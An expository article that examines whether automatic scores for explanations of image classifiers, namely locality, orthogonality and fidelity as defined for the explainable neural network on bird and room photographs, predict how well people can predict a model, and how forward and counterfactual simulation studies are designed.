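# Do automatic metrics for AI explanations predict human understanding? Locality, orthogonality and fidelity

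## Why score explanations without asking people?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings, which a training procedure adjusts until most of the outputs are right. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so there are none to look up afterwards. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that account for a network's output in a form people can inspect. They mostly judge these methods by proxy metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates without involving people, instead of measuring whether the explanations help people. Researchers have seldom tested whether these scores track human understanding.

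### One photograph, three explanations

*Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) uses the example of a network that sorts photographs into 200 species of bird. The network gives every species a score, and for a photograph of a European goldfinch, the goldfinch score is the highest. Why does the network score goldfinch highest?

One kind of answer is a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest over the pixels said to have contributed most to the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known way of making one. A late layer of the network holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the goldfinch score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It weights each grid by the result, adds the weighted grids together and discards any negative values.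 The sum (14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes) looks like a soft-edged blob when stretched over the photograph.

A blob shows little more than a location. If it covers both the head and the wing, the viewer can't tell whether the network responds to the red, the gold or the outline of the bird. Qi and colleagues therefore split the explanation into concept maps, one heat map for each of a few concepts that a computer extracts from the network. For the goldfinch, one map highlights the golden feathers, which contribute 63.1 to the score, and another highlights the red forehead, which contributes 15.2. People chose the names "golden feather" and "red forehead" by looking at the maps, since the method produces only heat maps and numbers.

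Those numbers come from a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to imitate the network's outputs. Here the surrogate is a small add-on network that takes the 4,096 values in one of the original network's late layers, reduces them to five concepts, and adds up the concepts' contributions to estimate the goldfinch score. Its explanation is the sum of 63.1 for gold, 15.2 for red, and whatever the remaining concepts add. The original network has already done most of the processing, so the surrogate doesn't start from the photograph. Qi and colleagues note that imitation gets easier the closer the add-on is to the final output.

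Explanations of language models often start from a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few features at a time, drawn from a large learned set. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

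### What the scores measure

Locality is how closely a heat map keeps to one part or object. A map confined to the goldfinch's forehead is more local than one that spreads over the head, the wing and the twig underneath. In the version Qi and colleagues use, a lower number means a more local map. Orthogonality is how uncorrelated several concepts, or their maps, are with one another. The feather map and the forehead map score well if they highlight different pixels. If both covered the wing, the second would add little. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's.

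High fidelity is easy to achieve on its own, as Qi and colleagues point out. A surrogate could take the network's goldfinch score as its only "concept" and return it unchanged. It would match the network perfectly, but the explanation would be circular: "it is a goldfinch because it scores highly as a goldfinch". Locality and orthogonality are there partly to rule out such explanations, on the assumption that a few separate, compact concepts are what a person can use.

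Researchers use the terms for fidelity inconsistently. Qi and colleagues call the surrogate's match to the network "faithfulness". Selvaraju and colleagues use the same word for how accurately a heat map explains the function the network has learned, which they test by covering patches of the image and recording how the score changes. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, prefer "correctness" and list "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as synonyms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation formulas, found that researchers often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably.

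Fidelity means that a surrogate's outputs match the network's. Faithfulness means that the parts of the input an explanation marks as important are the parts that drive the network's output. Fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a surrogate could reproduce every goldfinch score exactly and still come with a heat map that highlights the wrong feathers.

### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people

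In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels that the field still uses.

The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do a real task. For the bird network, a researcher could count the mistakes field surveyors make when identifying birds with and without the maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how well explanations written by people help with the same task, which sets a high baseline for a heat map.

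Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Participants can be members of the public, who are easier to find than experts and cost less. A researcher might show them two explanations and ask which is better. A more demanding test is forward simulation, in which the participant gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the network's output. The right answer is whatever the network produces, even if the network is wrong. If the network labels a goldfinch a canary, a participant who has understood it will say "canary". In a related test, counterfactual simulation, the participant gets an explanation, an input and the network's output, and has to say what must change for the network to give a different chosen output, such as "canary". Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants of this test. In one, someone alters the input, for instance by painting the goldfinch's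 red forehead grey, and the participant predicts how the output changes.

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations against a formal definition of quality, without human participants. Locality, orthogonality and fidelity are all metrics of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once someone had validated the property with people, though they also allowed it for methods too immature to test and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. On that view, a paper reporting that its maps are more local than a rival's relies on an earlier experiment showing that local maps help, and often no such experiment exists.

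### The case for formulas

The practical argument for automatic scoring is that a computer can score more candidate explanations than researchers could recruit people to test. The training objective for Qi and colleagues' surrogate contains six adjustable constants, and the number of concepts is a seventh setting. Trying three values of each gives 3⁷, or 2,187, candidate explanations for the goldfinch alone, and there are 199 other species. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 participants to compare four versions of an explanation, about fifty for each version. At that rate, testing all the goldfinch candidates would take about 109,000 participants.

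This is how the bird metrics came about. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same Oregon State University group, calls showing explanations to users the "proper" approach, but says it is too slow when an algorithm's designer wants to search thousands of parameter sets. It adds that participants have limited attention, which makes a study covering many categories expensive and hard to run. A study covering only a few raises the suspicion that the researchers picked the ones that made their method look good. Researchers also need ethics approval before starting.

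Work on language models has made human evaluation more of a bottleneck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) concerns AI systems that carry out interpretability research themselves, and treats manual evaluation as impractical at that scale, even though human judgement is often considered the gold standard. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that user studies are usually left until the late prototype stage because they are expensive. By then, developers may well have used an automatic metric to choose which version users see.

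A better argument for formulas than thrift is that people are poor judges of faithfulness by eye. Suppose the goldfinch heat map highlights the twig instead of the bird. Either the network relies on twigs, or the map is wrong, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the picture can't tell which. A calculation can test whether the network relies on the twig by covering it and recording the change in score. But this argument supports using formulas only to measure faithfulness. It gives no reason to think that a more faithful map, or a more local one, helps people predict the network.

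### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted 128 papers that reported a human evaluation of some kind, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in the Scopus database with a librarian's help. They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts had wording that suggested tests with people, and set aside 16 of those as off topic.

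That number is almost certainly too low. The search looked for a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but "study" was not on the list. It would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold undercount would only bring the share to 7%. That is fair, but the undercount could be more than tenfold, because "user study" is the most common name for what they were counting.

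For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By this count, 11% of the papers claimed a user study and 56% claimed a test of faithfulness. The share with user studies was higher, between 19% and 20%, for papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025. The method has some error, since the model agreed with the team on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Still, the results are close to those of Nauta and colleagues' older review of 300 papers, which, according to Suh and colleagues, found that one in five evaluated with users. A tenth to a fifth looks like a reasonable estimate of the share with user studies at the major conferences.

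Even this overstates how much the field tests understanding, because a user study does not necessarily test it. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative. Neither shows that anyone could predict what the model would do next.

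Researchers have proposed many formulas for scoring explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. About 17% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new evaluation metric, and fewer ran a user study.

### What it would take to validate a proxy

To check a score against people, one first needs a number for the people. Barez and colleagues suggest the gain in prediction:

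gain = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction matters, since people can often guess what a bird classifier will output just by recognising the bird.

A validated proxy should rank explanation methods in the same order as this gain does. If method A scores higher than method B on locality, and B scores higher than C, people should predict best with A's maps and worst with C's. Researchers rely on this when they use a score to choose between methods. Showing it requires a fair number of methods, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to the gain would still produce the right order one time in six.

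Agreement in ranking is not enough because, as Baer and colleagues point out, methods that differ in their scores also differ in visual appearance, sparsity and complexity, and any of these might be what helps or hinders the viewer. Raising the score while holding everything else fixed should also raise human performance. A parameter search depends on this, since it pushes one method's score as high as possible. If the score only happened to accompany good explanations in the past, the search can raise it without helping the viewer.

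An experimenter has to change one property of an explanation while holding the others fixed, which is difficult. Shrinking the goldfinch map to cover only the red forehead improves locality but leaves out the golden feathers, which contributed four times as much to the score. If people then predict worse, it could be because local maps are unhelpful or because this one has become unfaithful.

Passing both tests would validate the score only for the task in question. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should treat properties such as stability and sparsity as hypotheses to test for each task, and the same goes for locality. People already know what a forehead is, but a highlight confined to a small area may not help in the same way with data that means nothing to them at first sight, such as an unfamiliar electrical signal.

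## How are locality, orthogonality and fidelity calculated?

The goldfinch's feather and forehead maps come from a surrogate now called the explainable neural network (XNN), which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2017 and published in a journal in 2021. They devised their locality, orthogonality and fidelity scores to compare the XNN with rival methods, so the formulas are easiest to follow with some knowledge of how the XNN works.

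### From a layer to five concepts

The bird classifier itself stays unchanged. Qi and colleagues write the 4,096 numbers from its late layer as Z. The XNN takes Z through layers of 800 and 100 units down to the five concepts, E₁ to E₅. A linear rule multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated score = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + v₃E₃ + v₄E₄ + v₅E₅

The 63.1 for golden feathers and the 15.2 for the red forehead are two of these products. The sum has to match ŷ, the classifier's raw goldfinch score before the final step converts all 200 scores into probabilities. Probabilities must add up to one, so a goldfinch probability would also depend on how strongly the photograph resembled other species.

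Each species needs its own XNN. Qi and colleagues trained 200, each on 50 photographs of its species and 8,000 of other birds. They gave the 50 photographs extra weight so that the 8,000 didn't dominate the training.

The concepts are still only numbers at this point, so Qi and colleagues used a separate tool, ExcitationBP, to turn them into heat maps. It traces a concept's value back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. The team's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that this tool was not always reliable, because heat maps of its type tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classifier depends on them. Either ExcitationBP or the concepts themselves can therefore cause a poor locality or orthogonality score.

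### The training loss

Training searches for the weights that make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For the XNN the loss is

imitation error + β × rebuilding error + η × concept overlap + weight penalties

where β and η are constants that the designer picks. The weight penalties are a standard device for keeping all the weights small: each of the XNN's three sets of weights adds its sum of squares, multiplied by a constant of its own.

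The imitation error is the average of (estimated score − ŷ)² over the training photographs. Minimizing this error alone allows the circular explanation, because the XNN can reach zero error by setting E₁ equal to ŷ, giving E₁ a weight of 1 and ignoring the other concepts. In a less obvious version, the XNN spreads the same information over several nearly identical concepts. When Qi and colleagues trained a plain network with three concepts and no safeguard against this, two of the three came out very similar.

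To prevent copying, the XNN also has to work backwards, using the five concepts to rebuild the 4,096 numbers in Z. A copy of ŷ is little help with that, since two photographs can get the same goldfinch score from very different values of Z. But five concepts that rebuilt all of Z as well as possible would be a bad explanation too, because they would spend much of their capacity on twigs and sky. Qi and colleagues wanted the XNN to rebuild only some of the numbers, and they got this with a logarithm:

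rebuilding error = average over k of log(1 + q × Q_k)

Here Q_k is the mean squared error in rebuilding the k-th of the 4,096 numbers, and q is another constant. Suppose q is 1 and the XNN rebuilds two of the numbers badly, with an error of 50 each. Together they add log 51 + log 51 = 7.9 to the sum. If it rebuilds one perfectly and the other with an error of 100, the total error is the same but they add only log 101 = 4.6. Training therefore favours rebuilding some numbers well at the expense of the rest. It also has to keep the imitation error low, which pushes the five concepts towards the parts of Z that matter for the goldfinch score.

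Qi and colleagues call their design a "sparse reconstruction autoencoder". "Sparse" here means that the XNN rebuilds only a few of the layer's numbers, whereas in the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models, it means that only a few features are active at a time.

The concept overlap, or "pull-away term", discourages the XNN from learning the same concept twice. For each concept, list its values over all the training photographs. For each pair of lists, take the cosine, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. Then

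concept overlap = average over all pairs of cosine²

The formula comes from *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), where it stopped an image generator from producing clusters of similar samples. That paper uses the cosine rather than ordinary distance because the term then has a lowest possible value and doesn't change when the numbers are rescaled. Training the XNN therefore can't lower the overlap just by shrinking the concepts.

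Together these terms penalise copying but don't rule it out. One concept could still hold ŷ while the other four, with weights of zero in the linear rule, did the rebuilding. When Qi and colleagues tried more than five concepts, some contributed nothing. They took this as a sign that recognising one species may not need many concepts, which is plausible, but the loss alone doesn't establish it.

### Fidelity

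Qi and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The simpler is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated score and ŷ. For the other, they replace ŷ with the estimate, leave the classifier's scores for the remaining 199 species alone, and count how often the top-scoring species stays the same:

fidelity (regression) = average of |estimated score − ŷ|

fidelity (classification) = photographs whose label is unchanged ÷ all photographs

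Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a score of 40 for goldfinch and 25 for its second choice. Estimating the goldfinch score as 38 gives an absolute error of 2 and doesn't change the label, whereas estimating it as 24 gives an error of 16 and changes the label, because 24 is below the second choice's 25.

A poor surrogate can still leave most labels unchanged. Each XNN's test set held 8 to 10 photographs of its own species and 2,000 of others. If every photograph counts equally, a surrogate that always scored the species far too low would get only those 8 to 10 wrong, leaving about 99.5% of the labels unchanged. The mean error is better evidence of fidelity. It was 0.17 for the XNN on test photographs, and raw scores mostly run from 0 to 50.

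Neither calculation involves the heat maps, so Qi and colleagues ran a separate check on 30 randomly chosen species. They blacked out every pixel where a map was below 5% of its peak brightness, filled the gaps with an inpainting program and ran the classifier again. The classifier got 88.0% of the original photographs right, 84.3% with only the regions from the five concept maps left, and 67.4% with only the region from a single ExcitationBP map of the overall score for the species. This suggests that the concept maps cover most of what the classifier needs. The comparison with the single map is weaker evidence, because five maps can leave more of the photograph visible than one, and the test did not hold the visible area equal.

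### Orthogonality

For orthogonality, Qi and colleagues treat each heat map as a long list of pixel values and calculate the correlation between every pair of maps, pooled over the photographs. The results go into a table P with one row and one column per concept. Every entry on the diagonal is 1, since a map correlates perfectly with itself. If all the maps are uncorrelated, every other entry is 0. The two scores measure how far P is from that ideal:

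O1 = ‖P‖_F − √n

O2 = −log det P

The Frobenius norm, ‖P‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P, and n is the number of concepts. The determinant, det P, is 1 when the maps are uncorrelated and falls to 0 when one map is an exact combination of others. Lower is better for both scores, and the best value is 0.

If two maps have a correlation of 0.5, P has two entries of 1 and two of 0.5. Its squared entries sum to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so O1 = √2.5 − √2 = 0.17. Its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so O2 = −log 0.75 = 0.29. At a correlation of 0.9, O1 is 0.49 and O2 is 1.66. For identical maps, O1 reaches only 0.59, while O2 is infinite. O2 is therefore the better measure for a designer who mainly wants to catch duplicates.

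O1 grows with the number of concepts. For example, five maps with every pair correlated at 0.4 have an O1 of 0.63, while eight such maps have an O1 of 1.29. O1 and O2 both treat negative correlations like positive ones. Two maps that split a photograph in half, each bright exactly where the other is dark, have a correlation of −1 and score as badly as two identical maps, though a person might find them a very clear pair.

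The pull-away term in the loss compares concept values across photographs, while the orthogonality scores, O1 and O2, compare where the maps fall. Nearly every goldfinch photograph that shows golden feathers also shows a red forehead, so the values of those two concepts tend to rise and fall together. That gives them a high cosine, which raises the loss even if their maps never overlap.

### Locality

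Scoring locality requires knowing where the parts of the bird are. Qi and colleagues took these locations from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), which added them to a public collection of bird photographs. According to Caltech, the dataset has 11,788 photographs, each with a box around the bird and the locations of 15 parts. Each location is a single point in the middle of the part, so it doesn't show the part's size or shape.

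Qi and colleagues divided the box into regions by assigning every pixel to the nearest part point (a Voronoi diagram). They did this because reading the heat map's brightness only at each point worked for a beak but failed for a wing, since their maps mostly highlighted the wing's edges and the point is in its centre. Wings and tails then always scored much higher than beaks and eyes because their regions were much bigger, so Qi and colleagues gave pixels less weight the further they were from the part's point. Everything outside the box counts as a sixteenth part, "context", to detect classifiers that rely on the background.

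The result is a share of the map's brightness, or mass, for each part. Qi and colleagues average these shares over the photographs, rescale them to sum to 1, and take the entropy:

locality = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share on each part. Suppose the forehead map has 0.7 of its mass on the forehead, 0.2 on the crown and 0.1 on the beak. Its locality is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80. Raising e to that power gives 2.2, the "effective" number of parts: the map is about as spread out as one that divides its mass evenly between 2.2 parts. A map entirely on one part scores 0. One spread evenly over all sixteen scores log 16, or 2.77.

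Because the averaging comes before the entropy, the score depends both on how compact a map is in each photograph and on whether it lands on the same part every time. A concept that falls wholly on the forehead in half the photographs and on the tail in the rest scores log 2 = 0.69, although every map is perfectly local. Similarly, one XNN concept for the downy woodpecker landed on the red head spot in males, which females lack, and on the stripes of the head and body in females. The retrospective says such cases are common. If either of two features is enough to identify a species, one concept meaning "A or B" imitates the classifier perfectly and doesn't reduce orthogonality, so locality is the only one of the three scores likely to get worse.

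The entropy also doesn't depend on which parts hold the mass. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.80 whether the parts are neighbours (forehead, crown and beak) or far apart (tail, beak and leg). A good score doesn't show that the map is on the right part either. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that first predict named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then use these to predict the species. In one model they made every attribute score depend on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that it was local by design. They trained it in the usual way for this dataset, with the same attribute labels for every photograph of a species. The patch fell near the labelled part 80% of the time for head attributes but 18% of the time for body attributes, because the model mostly predicted body, wing and tail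 attributes from the head. Blurring the head lowered the attribute scores by 0.76 on average (on a scale from −1 to 1), compared with 0.14 for blurring other parts. A "wing" attribute predicted from the head could have almost perfect entropy even though its map is on the wrong part.

### The scores on birds

Qi and colleagues compared the XNN with several alternatives on all 200 species. The plain network is trained only to imitate. The imitating autoencoder is trained both to imitate and to rebuild all of Z, while the plain autoencoder is trained only to rebuild Z. Lasso is a statistical method that picks a few of the 4,096 numbers and combines them linearly. The number of effective parts below is e raised to the average locality.

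| Method | Labels unchanged | O1 | O2 | Locality | Effective parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 99.99% | 0.66 | 2.43 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| Plain network | 100.0% | 0.98 | 4.91 | 2.44 | 11.4 |
| Imitating autoencoder | 99.98% | 0.88 | 3.51 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| Plain autoencoder | 69.28% | 0.63 | 2.39 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| Lasso | 71.53% | 1.21 | 3.99 | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| One ExcitationBP map | – | – | – | 2.57 | 13.0 |

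No method scores best on every metric, and those that win on only one do badly on others. The plain network has the best fidelity because it reproduces the classifier perfectly, but its concepts overlap and spread over eleven parts. The plain autoencoder has the best O1, meaning its maps are the least correlated, but it can't reproduce the classifier.

The XNN is a good compromise, very close to the best on fidelity and orthogonality and ahead of the other methods on locality. Its lead over the plain network on orthogonality is expected, since its loss contains a term for keeping concepts apart. Its maps still overlap a good deal, though. With five maps, its O1 of 0.66 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.41 between pairs, compared with 0.52 for the plain network and 0.40 for the plain autoencoder.

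Lasso's O1 of 1.21 is the worst in the table, but it needs to be corrected for the number of maps. On a sample of 30 species, Lasso selected eight numbers on average, and for eight maps an O1 of 1.21 means a typical correlation of about 0.38, slightly better than the XNN's. Lasso's main weakness is fidelity. With eight numbers, its mean error on test photographs was 3.70. With 232, too many for a short explanation, the error was still 1.03, about six times the XNN's.

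### The scores on rooms

Birds are a favourable case for locality because people tell species apart by particular parts. Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of ten kinds of room, such as kitchens and waiting rooms, using labelled objects in place of body parts. These labels cover each object's full outline, so the researchers did not need the Voronoi regions.

| Method | Labels unchanged | O1 | O2 | Locality | Effective objects |
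|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 94.79% | 0.23 | 0.56 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| Plain network | 94.86% | 0.35 | 0.89 | 2.78 | 16.0 |
| Imitating autoencoder | 93.29% | 0.46 | 1.08 | 2.78 | 16.1 |
| Plain autoencoder | 88.42% | 0.27 | 0.59 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| Lasso | 88.55% | 0.47 | 0.92 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| One ExcitationBP map | – | – | – | 2.76 | 15.8 |

Qi and colleagues describe these results as similar to those for birds. That is true of fidelity, and the XNN now leads on orthogonality too, but the locality results are less similar. Splitting one heat map into five concepts cut the effective number of parts from thirteen to seven on birds, but barely changed the locality score on rooms. The best and worst methods on rooms differ by about one object in sixteen, and the XNN's lead over Lasso is 0.007.

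This is probably largely because there are hundreds of object labels, and they are finer-grained than the concepts. A map that covers only a bed may fall on regions labelled bed, blanket, comforter, cushion, pillow and sheet. If its mass is divided evenly among those six, its locality is log 6 = 1.79, although a viewer would say it shows one thing.

### Does 1.97 mean seven parts?

The retrospective recounts an objection from reviewers to the bird result. A locality of 1.97 means that the average concept covers about seven of the bird's fifteen parts, which hardly seems local and is much broader than "red forehead". The reviewers also asked whether classifiers really rely on small regions.

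The team replies that the labels are partly to blame. Six of the fifteen parts lie in the head, a very small region where a smooth, blurry map easily drifts from one part to the next. *SCOUT* (2020), a paper on explanations that contrast two classes, lists the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape and throat among the parts. The single-point labels also add error.

The arithmetic partly supports them. A map that covered the head evenly and nothing else would score log 6 = 1.79, equivalent to six parts, while a map split evenly between the tail and one leg would score log 2 = 0.69, equivalent to two. A concept for the head as a whole could therefore look three times as spread out as one that joined two unrelated parts of the body. But the crowding of part points on the head can only explain high scores for concepts about the head. The goldfinch's golden feathers are on its body, where the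 part points are further apart, so seven effective parts there would mean a map that covers most of the bird.

Qi and colleagues also made and scored a heat map for each of the 4,096 numbers in Z, the units from which the XNN builds its concepts. These maps had an average locality of 1.97, the same as for the concepts, so the high figure is mostly due to the classifier's layer, the heat-map tool or the labels. The XNN may be doing as well as it can on that layer, but its concepts may still not be local enough for a person to use.

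Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, later worked with the same birds and had the same shortage of labels. They tested whether concept maps fall on the right part, using a different explanation method that adds named concepts to a trained classifier. The rigorous test would be to measure the overlap between the map and the part's true outline. Without outlines, they checked whether the part's centre point fell in the brightest region of the map. For the most important concept in each photograph, the brightest twelfth of the image contained the point 13.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a region of that size placed at random. Some of the misses may be unfair, because a good wing map can miss the middle of the wing, which is why Qi and colleagues gave up on centre points. But that explanation is less convincing when the region covers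 half the image and still misses the point 41% of the time. Aysel and colleagues present their results as sanity checks and say that the scores do not directly measure how useful an explanation is.

Researchers have converted the point labels into regions in different ways. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) turns each point into a square 10 pixels wide, so every part has some area, but a wing has the same area as an eye. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) merges the fifteen points into seven regions, one of which is the whole head. If Qi and colleagues had scored locality that way, the same map spread evenly over the head would have scored a perfect 0 instead of 1.79. Locality scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same list of parts.

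The retrospective calls for a dataset with every pixel labelled and the parts arranged in a hierarchy, so that a researcher could score one concept against "head" and another against "forehead". PASCAL-Parts, another existing dataset, was unsuitable because its parts were too coarse. Labels like these are slow to make. For *Improving Few-Shot Part Segmentation using Coarse Supervision* (2022), researchers outlined the parts in 299 of the bird photographs, about 2.5% of the collection, and estimated that outlining parts takes five to ten times as much work as outlining the whole bird.

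## How do researchers test whether a person can predict a model?

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers compare how well people predict the model's behavior with and without it. This is difficult because people can score well without learning anything about the model.

### Forward simulation, step by step

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of models that classify film reviews and census records. Applied to the bird network, their forward test would go like this:

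1. The participant studies 16 photographs, each with the true species and the network's output, but no explanation.
2. She puts them away and predicts the network's output for 16 or 32 new photographs.
3. She studies the first 16 again, now with an explanation of each output.
4. She puts them away and predicts the outputs for the same new photographs as in step 2.

The gain is the person's accuracy in step 4 minus their accuracy in step 2. Step 1 matters because people can learn a lot about a model just by watching it, and the gain should count only what the explanation adds.

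The participant never sees an explanation for a photograph she is tested on, so the explanations help only if she learns something general from them, such as that a red forehead raises the goldfinch score. She also has to remember what she learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported struggling to do. Other researchers show the explanation next to the test item, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. The participant then has less to remember, but the explanation may reveal the model's output.

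### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited copy of the input, then predicts the model's output for the edited copy. She works through the whole set without explanations, then repeats it with an explanation of each original output. The researchers picked the edits so that the output stayed the same half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same set-up with both people and language models as predictors.

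Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that participants find the change themselves. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people this way on two small networks, one that graded wines and one that classified mushrooms. Each wine or mushroom had six attributes, and participants had to move one slider as little as possible to flip the network's output. Some had learned from a decision tree that imitated the network, and others from a list of weights. On wine, the weights group succeeded 43.6% of the time and the tree group 26.8%. In the forward test on wine, people who could see the tree were right 74.8% of the time.

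Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual questions are harder than forward ones. They probably are, but the percentages alone don't show it, because guessing gets half of the two-way forward questions right and there is no reason to expect a random slider move to work half the time. The percentages also exclude 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly half of those who tried to take part.

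### What to compare the explanation with

Most studies compare people who see explanations with people who see none, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). This baseline is a problem because a heat map gives people something extra to look at. They may try harder or study the photograph for longer, and so predict better regardless of what the map shows.

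To check whether explanations help only by making people pay more attention, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) added a group whose heat maps marked whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of what the model used. If people predict the model better with real maps than with no maps, but no better than with these, the improvement probably comes from the extra attention.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo that is harder to spot, a fluent written explanation from a different case. The task was to judge the size of a model's error. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences small enough to be chance. The right text still raised confidence. Without the placebo, a researcher might have attributed the 2.9-point gain to the content of the explanations and sought a larger sample to confirm it.

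Researchers can use a misleading explanation to test whether people use the content at all. If researchers moved the highlight from the goldfinch's forehead to the twig and people still predicted the network equally well, they must have been ignoring the map. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. So people do use such content, although that experiment measured how well they identified the bird, not how well they predicted the model.

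### When the explanation gives away the answer

LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, explains an output by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input. The explanation includes the sum, which estimates the output, so a participant who sees it next to the test item can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing. In their own forward test, they used different items for each.

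Written explanations are especially prone to revealing the model's output. For example, "The red forehead is typical of a goldfinch" names the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measured the problem by having a language model guess the output from the explanation alone. The guess was correct for about 85% of the human-written explanations in one collection and about 97% in another.

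The paper adjusts for leaking, though it doesn't treat it as a fault in an explanation. It splits the items into those where the explanation alone gives the answer and those where it doesn't, calculates the gain in each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. If 90 of 100 explanations leak, and predictions improve by 30 points on those items and by 2 points on the other 10, the ordinary average gain is 27.2 points and the adjusted gain is 16. The adjustment reduces the effect of leaking but doesn't remove it, because the leaking items still have half the weight and supply 15 of the 16 points in this example.

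### When the person already knows the answer

Suppose a network has only two outputs, goldfinch and canary, and is right 90% of the time. A birdwatcher is also right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the network's. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer because there are only two outputs, so they agree on 82% of the photographs. The birdwatcher can therefore predict the network's output 82% of the time just by naming the bird, even if she has never seen how the network behaves.

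In practice, the person's errors and the model's are unlikely to be independent. Both may misclassify a blurred photograph, which raises their agreement further. If they misclassified exactly the same photographs, they would agree on every photograph in the test.

Subtracting a no-explanation baseline accounts for the 82%, but a gain above it may not reflect a better understanding of the network. Suppose the heat map draws the birdwatcher's attention to the red forehead, and she now names every bird correctly. Her agreement with the network rises by 8 points to 90% because she has learned something about goldfinches, even though she has learned nothing about the network.

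Hase and Bansal solved this by choosing test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. The birdwatcher would then agree with the model on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of items, which is no better than guessing, and she would still agree on 50% if she identified every bird correctly. The drawback is that the model errs far more often in the test than in ordinary use, where their film-review model was right 81% of the time.

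Another solution is to hide what the labels mean. Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the mushroom classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of "edible" and "poisonous", so that nobody could answer from what they knew about mushrooms. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can also bypass the explanation, so replacing the people with them doesn't avoid the problem.

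### When everyone gets the conditions in the same order

Hase and Bansal's participants always made predictions first without explanations and then with them. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and already seen every test item. Practice could therefore account for some of the improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute entirely to the explanations. The study had no group that did both rounds without explanations, which would have measured the effect of practice. Comparisons between the five explanation methods are more reliable, because practice should help all the groups about equally.

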